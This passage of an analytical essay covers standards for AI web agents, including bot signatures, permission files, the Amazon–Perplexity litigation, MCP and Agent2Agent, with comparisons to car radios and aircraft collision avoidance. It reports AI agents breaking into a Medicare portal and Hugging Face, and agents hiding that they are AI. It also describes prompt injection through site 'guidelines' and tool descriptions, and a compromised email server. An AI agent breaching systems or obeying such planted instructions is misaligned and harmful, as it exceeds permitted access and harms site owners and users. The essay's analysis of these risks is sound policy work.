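The draft has no label for much of what web agents do. An agent that summarises a page for its user isn't training a model, and the draft doesn't count summaries as search. The owner's preference about that use is "unknown" however the owner sets the two labels, and the draft doesn't recommend what an agent should do in that case. Capital letters also make the whole statement invalid, so an owner who writes "Train-AI=n" has expressed no preference.

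IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists August 2026 as the group's target for submitting both documents for approval. The August draft still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus. Compliance would be voluntary even with a finished standard, because the group's charter excludes technical enforcement. Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism". Some countries may attach legal obligations to the labels, which would probably change companies' behaviour more than the wording would.

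### Signing a request

A site that wants to treat bots differently first has to know which bot is asking. Most bots give a name with each request, but anyone can use any name. Sites can also check the network address a request comes from, but many companies rent addresses from the same cloud providers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a more reliable method, which the IETF's Web Bot Auth group is developing. It works roughly as follows:

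1. The company that runs an agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to produce a signature. The signature covers the name of the site and the address of the public key, along with the times when it was created and will expire.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy.
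4. The site uses the public key to check the signature. Only somebody with the private key could have produced a valid one.
5. The site applies its own policy, for example by admitting the agent, limiting its requests or refusing it.

The company and the site don't need to have dealt with each other before. In principle, a small archive can publish a key as easily as Google can, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation fears that sites will admit only bots on an approved list.

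A valid signature proves that a holder of a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent means well or whether its user authorised a purchase. A company can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and start again with a new one. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the system for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Such clients can build a record by keeping the same address, so a site can give more access to an agent that has behaved well for a year than to one it has never seen.

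Another weakness is that someone could copy a signature and reuse it. In its simplest form, a signature is valid for any page on the site until it expires, which the draft recommends should be within 24 hours. An agent can reduce the risk by tying its signature to a single page.

The September 2026 document is a draft that expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. Some agents already send signatures in an older format, which meets the engineers' own test of having running code.

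### Saying what an agent may do on a page

Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which covers the clicking and form-filling that robots.txt leaves out. It can hold three kinds of entry:

- **Rules for parts of a page.** An agent may click "Post" at most ten times an hour, or must ask a person before following a link.
- **Guidelines in ordinary language.** An agent that creates an account must add "_bot" to its username, or must not send direct messages to users.
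- **Links to a better entrance.** If the site has an interface built for software, such as a Model Context Protocol server, the file tells the agent where to find it.

Ordinary software can apply the first kind. Many agents work through a browser controlled by a program, which can check the file before each click and block forbidden ones, whatever the language model has decided. The guidelines go into the model's instructions, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. They also create a security risk, because the owner of a hostile site could write "guidelines" meant to manipulate the agent. Marro and colleagues advise developers to trust the file no more than any other text on the page.

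A limit of ten posts an hour per agent also doesn't cap the total. If each agent's own software keeps the count, 1,000 agents can make 10,000 posts an hour without breaking the rule. The coordinators in the radio band solve the same problem by adding up the interference from every station. On a website, only the owner can add up the posts from every agent.

The proposal comes from a group of researchers, not a recognised standards body. They have built a Python library that reads the files and a tool that writes them, so a developer could try the system now. They expect it to suit shops, booking services and research archives better than sites funded by advertising, which lose money when an agent visits in place of a person. Like robots.txt, the file can't stop anyone who ignores it. Its main use would be to let a site distinguish agents that follow its rules from those that don't, instead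 of blocking them all, which also shuts out automated tools that help people with disabilities use websites.

### Must a user's agent identify itself?

All these protocols are more useful if agents identify themselves as agents. However, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not by default disclose to users or third parties, such as websites, that they were AI.

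Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on behalf of a real person.

Amazon argues that anyone who offers to buy from other businesses on customers' behalf should "operate openly" and accept it when a business refuses. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with the restaurants they take orders for. Amazon also says Comet gives customers a much worse shopping experience, and Amazon has raised concerns about the security of customers' data.

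Perplexity responds that the assistant works for the user. In a post quoted by CX Dive, the company accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor", which Perplexity takes to include having an assistant act for them. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity also said in the post that Comet keeps customers' login details only on their own devices, and that Amazon cares more about showing people advertisements and sponsored results than about making shopping easier.

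Neither comparison fits Comet well. A delivery app runs a business that depends on the restaurant's, whereas Comet's user already has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand. But a human assistant serves one household, while a single company's software could steer millions of purchases, so a shop would have good reason to want to know whose software it was. PPC Land reports that Amazon has itself tested a feature, "Buy For Me", that buys products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers, which makes its position less simple than its statement suggests.

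In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the main question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking. The court held that the user does, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people who use agents to criminal liability.

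The court limited its ruling to that law and the facts before it. It did not decide whether an agent must identify itself, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. That could move the legal risk onto customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users, since the court treats them as the ones who accessed the store.

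Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the request failed on 10 September, so the order stayed lifted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it may matter a lot, because the August ruling depended on the facts given to the court. The case is still open, and in the meantime the hacking law does not stop Comet's users from shopping on Amazon.

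Amazon had blocked another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, the evening before. People who sent Muse to the store began to see a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them, but the company did not respond to reporters' questions about the block. The notices show that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits without Muse's help.

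### Why an honest agent may lose

If a shop admits 60% of the agents that identify themselves but fails to notice 90% of those that don't, a developer who wants a working product does better by not identifying her agent, even if she would rather be open. The crossing game creates the same incentive to hide, because pedestrians can take advantage of a driverless car only if they can recognise it.

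The shop can give agents a reason to identify themselves by detecting more of the silent ones or admitting more of the open ones. If it detected half of the silent agents, 50% of them would get in, compared with 60% of the open ones. But if it refuses every agent that identifies itself, agents have no reason to do so, however many silent ones it detects. PPC Land reports that Amazon changed its robots.txt file in August 2025 to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. An agent from one of these companies that identified itself and obeyed the file would have had to leave.

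The dispute conflates two duties: an agent's duty to say what it is and a site's duty to let it in. The case for requiring agents to identify themselves is strong, since a site that knows who runs an agent can slow it down or report a fault instead of blocking everyone. But if the law required disclosure and let the largest shops refuse any agent, those shops could shut out competitors' assistants. A disclosure rule would be fairer, and developers would be more likely to follow it, if large shops had to give a reason for refusing an agent that had identified itself and behaved well.

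### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which is more serious than ignoring a request such as robots.txt. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

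A system that holds health records needs more protection than signals an agent is free to ignore. Its owner needs barriers that work against a visitor who ignores every published rule, and the agent's developer needs limits on where the agent can go that don't depend on its judgement. Passwords and access controls have always had to withstand human intruders. Now the intruder can also be a product of a well-known company that never intended to break in, and a persistent agent may treat a barrier as just another obstacle to finishing its task.

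The portal's staff could have used a signature on the agent's requests to find out whom to call, but only if the agent was still signing them and somebody was checking. The three-month delay before the government heard about the breach of its own system is the easier problem to fix. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the two companies also had no standard way to reach each other. A rule could require AI companies to tell a system's owner within days of discovering that an agent has broken into it, and this wouldn't require any agent to cooperate.

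## What earlier standards show about timing

Regulators and engineers have set coordination standards at different stages of a technology's use. In 1999 the FCC reserved radio spectrum for cars to warn each other, long before anyone sold a car that could use it. Aviation authorities required collision-avoidance devices only after airliners had collided. AI companies are writing protocols for agents that people already use.

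### The car radio that few people bought

A car with dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), the 1999 technology, broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second. Another equipped car can use these broadcasts to work out that both will reach a blind junction at the same time, and warn its driver. Roadside units can also broadcast, for example, when a traffic light will change.

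According to the FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), the original reservation covered 75 MHz. Very few vehicles ever used it. In 2018 the US transport department expected about 18,000 vehicles to have add-on radios by the end of the year, out of roughly 270 million on American roads. A vehicle with one of these radios would meet another in about one of every 15,000 random encounters. General Motors put the radio in one Cadillac model in 2017. Toyota planned to start fitting it in 2021 but suspended the plan in 2019, saying it needed more commitment from other carmakers and the government.

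In December 2016 the federal road safety regulator proposed requiring the radios in new cars, but it never adopted the rule. In 2020 the FCC opened 45 MHz of the band to indoor Wi-Fi. It kept the other 30 MHz for road safety and assigned it to a rival technology, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), which can't communicate with DSRC. ITS America and state highway officials sued to get the 45 MHz back and lost in 2022.

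The FCC then took four years to issue final technical rules for C-V2X, so early users needed waivers. ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) welcomed the end of the waivers. The rules specify how a C-V2X radio must transmit but don't require any carmaker to fit one. DSRC users had two years to switch, and the old roadside units lose their authorisation on 14 December 2026 (FCC, 2025). Utah's transport department told the FCC that it couldn't switch off its in-vehicle units remotely. It planned to replace them all, working at night.

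C-V2X, the rival technology, can't explain the first 17 years, because engineers finished its first standard only around 2017. It probably made carmakers hesitate after that. Ford announced in 2019 that it would use C-V2X, while Toyota had chosen DSRC, so a company that picked either one risked joining the wrong network.

A weak benefit to early adopters fits the whole period much better. A car that brakes when its own radar detects an obstacle is safer on its first day, unlike the first car with a DSRC radio. One reason the FCC gave for shrinking the band in 2020 was that other technology already provided many of the promised safety features. It also cited the small number of projects, roadside units and equipped vehicles, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Allowing unlicensed use in the 5.9 GHz band*.

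The lack of a mandate is part of the same explanation, because a mandate is the usual remedy when early adopters get little benefit. Americans buy about 17 million new vehicles a year, so a rule covering all of them would have equipped about 6% of the fleet annually and reached the 25% adoption threshold from the earlier radio example in about four years. A mandate may not be the only remedy. Volkswagen began fitting a European version of the same radio as standard in the Golf in 2019, although no law required it, and a maker that sells hundreds of thousands of cars a year can supply much of the network itself.

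The FCC made the spectrum available early, but no authority gave anyone a strong reason to use it. The FCC also wrote its rules for the 3.5 GHz band years before full commercial service, yet companies used that band heavily because each base station was useful to its owner from the start.

Few vehicles had DSRC, so it was not locked in and the FCC could replace it fairly cheaply. The greater loss was that 75 MHz of spectrum stood mostly unused for two decades. The FCC then took most of that spectrum away from road safety in November 2020, a month after Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix. The timing was awkward because driverless cars could make more use than human drivers of messages with which vehicles share what their sensors detect and coordinate their manoeuvres. The Institute of Transportation Engineers warned that the remaining 30 MHz would probably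 leave no room for those messages.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

In 1986 an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress responded by requiring airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The requirement applied in the United States from 1993 and in Europe and the Middle East from 2000, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigation of the Überlingen collision. The device works roughly as follows:

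1. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The replies contain each aircraft's altitude, and the device works out its distance and how fast it is approaching.
2. The device estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds are left and issues a command when 35 are left, according to the FAA.
3. If both aircraft have the device, each sends the other its chosen direction, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both devices choose the same direction at once, the one with the higher identification number switches.
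4. The pilots should respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. The device keeps checking, and can ask for 2,500 feet a minute or reverse the command.

As on the narrow road, either pairing of directions would work, and the identification number breaks a tie without any negotiation.

At Überlingen, the two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots. Their devices issued paired commands when they were 7.1 nautical miles apart, 36 seconds from collision. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its device told the crew to descend, to keep the flight paths from crossing. If both crews had responded in five seconds, each aircraft would have had about 30 seconds to move 750 feet, and they would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart.

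### Two collisions in the making

Aviation authorities had a warning 17 months before the Überlingen collision. On 31 January 2001, near Yaizu, Japan, a controller told the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend just as their collision-avoidance device told them to climb. The device on a nearby DC-10 told its crew to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail and thought the controller had taken the DC-10 into account, so he followed the controller's instruction and both aircraft descended.

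Eurocontrol's *Near collision over Yaizu* (ACAS II Bulletin, 2022) estimates that the 747 and the DC-10, which carried 677 people between them, missed each other by 130 feet. Fullbrook (2002) puts the gap at only ten metres. The 747's last-second dive injured 100 people. If its crew had obeyed the collision-avoidance device, they would have passed roughly 2,000 feet above the DC-10.

Japanese investigators asked for international rules to give an aircraft's collision avoidance system priority over the air traffic controller. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives the date of their report as 12 July 2002, which was 11 days after the collision over Überlingen.

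The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual collision warning, and he was occupied with a late arrival at another airport.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The devices tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
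| 22 | The Boeing's device tells its crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | The Tupolev's device tells its crew to climb faster, and the controller's radar first shows the Boeing's descent |
| 0 | The aircraft collide about 1,100 feet below where they started |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that the device's command was to climb. The first time, the commander answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. Investigators thought the commander might not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite command. The crew had passed a course on the device but had never practised with it in a simulator, and Russia didn't require the device on domestic flights.

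The written rules could have supported either decision. An international annex of mostly technical specifications required pilots to avoid manoeuvring against the device's commands, but the operating procedures left them "full authority" to choose. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres but also described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions.

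In August, ICAO (2002) warned governments that a manoeuvre against a command could bring two aircraft closer together because the devices coordinate their commands. Its revised requirement for airlines' manuals took effect on 27 November 2003, nearly 17 months after the Überlingen collision. If ICAO had acted as quickly after the near miss in Japan, the change would have taken effect on 29 June 2002, two days before the collision. Regulators had almost everything that people who favour learning from deployment could want from a near miss, including surviving crews and a detailed investigation, but they still changed the rule too late.

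Engineers took much longer to change the software. The devices at Überlingen could reverse a command, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Because both were descending at nearly the same rate, the gap stayed too small. A later version, 7.1, can reverse commands in such encounters. At Überlingen it could have commanded the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending. European rules required large aircraft to have this version by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. Waymo, by contrast, corrected its whole fleet within weeks of finding the school bus fault.

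### When a machine should outrank a person

The device should take priority in those last 35 seconds because, unlike the controller, it is coordinating with the other aircraft. The Zurich controller's radar picture was also up to 12 seconds old. He usually had the better overview, though, and would have resumed control once the danger had passed.

In other situations, the same reasoning can favour the person. A police officer who closes a freeway may know about debris that a driverless car can't detect, so the car should obey her even if its own sensors show a clear road. A general rule to trust machines or to trust people would get one of these cases wrong, so a rule of precedence has to specify who outranks whom in a particular situation and when that priority ends.

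People must also know when a rule applies. Controllers already had instructions not to redirect an aircraft whose pilot reported a TCAS command, but the Zurich controller never heard the report. The German investigators asked ICAO to develop a way for TCAS to send its commands to controllers automatically. With that link, the controller might have known about the conflict 36 seconds before the Überlingen collision.

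TCAS is therefore an odd example of a standard that came "after". Airliners had collided before regulators required it, but engineers had agreed on the messages between devices before most aircraft carried one. Those messages worked over both Japan and Germany, where the devices chose opposite directions as intended. However, regulators had left the rules for pilots unclear, and they could have written a simple order of precedence without experience of thousands of encounters.

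### Agent protocols that spread before they were finished

Suppose a user asks her agent to move a dental appointment to an afternoon when she is free. The agent can check her calendar through the Model Context Protocol, in an exchange that works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software connects to the calendar's server and establishes which version of the protocol they share.
2. It asks what tools the server offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
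3. The language model reads the descriptions, picks a tool that finds free times and supplies next week's dates.
4. The software sends the request, and the server returns the free times or an error.

Her agent can then contact the clinic's agent through Agent2Agent:

1. It fetches the clinic agent's "card", a file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. It sends a message asking for a new time. The clinic's agent opens a task with its own number and status.
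3. If the only free slot is with a different dentist, the clinic's agent marks the task as needing input and asks whether that is acceptable.
4. After the answer, it books the slot, marks the task as complete and returns the details.

The clinic doesn't have to reveal its full diary or which model it uses. Agent2Agent also gives agents a standard way to stop and ask a question, which driverless cars lack when they meet a police officer.

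About a year after its release in November 2024, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits and 10,000 active servers. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same kit each time they build a program. Even so, the protocol has spread far faster than DSRC did. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes its growth partly to its openness and partly to developers' need to connect models to outside tools.

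There is less evidence about Agent2Agent. Google announced it in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, but a company can endorse a protocol without its agents using it to contact another company's agents. Agent2Agent also has more of the car radio's problem, because the patient's agent can't use it with a clinic that has no agent.

Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, in June 2025, and both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. According to The Stack, the eight companies in that foundation's top tier each paid $350,000, which gives them influence over its strategy, budget and choice of technical projects. A university or a charity would find that much harder to afford than Google or Microsoft would.

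Developers found serious gaps in the Model Context Protocol after people had started using it. The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check what a client was authorised to do, and a revision added one in March 2025. A hostile server can also hide instructions in ordinary-language descriptions like those in the calendar example, because the model has to read them to choose a tool.

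A server can also become malicious later. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that, after a series of harmless versions, a server for sending email had begun copying every message to an outside address. Each request and reply could still follow the protocol, which specifies how to call a tool but can't establish that the tool does only what is described. Agent2Agent's cards have a similar limit, since a clinic's card can list an appointment service without proving that the agent is competent or that the clinic authorised it.

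The designers could have foreseen the need for authorisation, because websites had dealt with the same problem for decades. They would have found it harder to predict which attacks on language models would matter most. Early release was therefore a better way to learn about attacks such as hidden instructions than about authorisation.

### Governments join in

NIST published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* in February 2026, 15 months after the Model Context Protocol was released. NIST wants to support industry-led standards, help communities maintain open protocols, and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity. The announcement includes no plan for NIST to write a mandatory protocol of its own.

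The initiative began with consultations. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned meetings from April on barriers to AI adoption in particular industries. These subjects are sensible because they cover weaknesses that had already appeared in use, but a consultation doesn't give developers a standard to follow.

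The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. These mostly cover how companies manage risk, data and quality, rather than the messages between agents. Developers in China started the Agent Network Protocol, an open-source alternative to Agent2Agent. The World Wide Web Consortium has hosted a community group on agent protocols since 2025, though such groups can publish proposals but not official web standards.

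### Differences other than timing

The three histories are only weak evidence that later standards do better. The early car radio failed while TCAS and the Model Context Protocol spread, but that exact pattern would occur one time in eight if every standard had an even chance of catching on, regardless of timing. The cases are also a poor sample because they are well known and their outcomes were already known.

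| | DSRC | TCAS | Model Context Protocol | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful to the first user?** | Hardly | Yes, if other aircraft report their altitude | Yes, with one useful server | Only if another agent uses it |
| **Did a government require it?** | No | Yes | No | No |
| **How can users get a new version?** | New radios | Certified updates to each aircraft | Software updates | Software updates |
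| **How do failures come to light?** | Few people notice a warning they never received | Investigators study collisions and near misses | Researchers and users find faults | Researchers and users find faults |

A standard's usefulness to its first user explains its adoption at least as well as timing does. TCAS can issue commands even when the other aircraft has only a transponder that reports its altitude, which many aircraft already carried for air traffic control. The first airline to install TCAS was therefore safer straight away. TCAS was also mandatory, so we can't tell how far it would have spread otherwise.

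Other cases weaken the pattern further. The 3.5 GHz band was heavily used even though its rules came early. Robots.txt got a formal specification only after website owners had used it for 28 years, and many bots still ignore it.

A better test would compare the same technology in places that standardized it at different times. For example, Europe required TCAS seven years after the United States, so researchers could compare near misses in the two regions during those years. They would have to allow for differences in traffic and air traffic control. Researchers could also use data from Volkswagen's radios in Europe to estimate how much benefit American drivers missed, if the company published how often one car's warning prevented another's crash.

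Neither comparison would settle whether to standardize an agent's full behaviour early. DSRC and the two agent protocols mainly govern messages, and TCAS adds a command for one specific type of emergency. None of them specifies how long a driverless car should wait at a dark traffic light, or how many cars may stop in a district before the rest must stay away.
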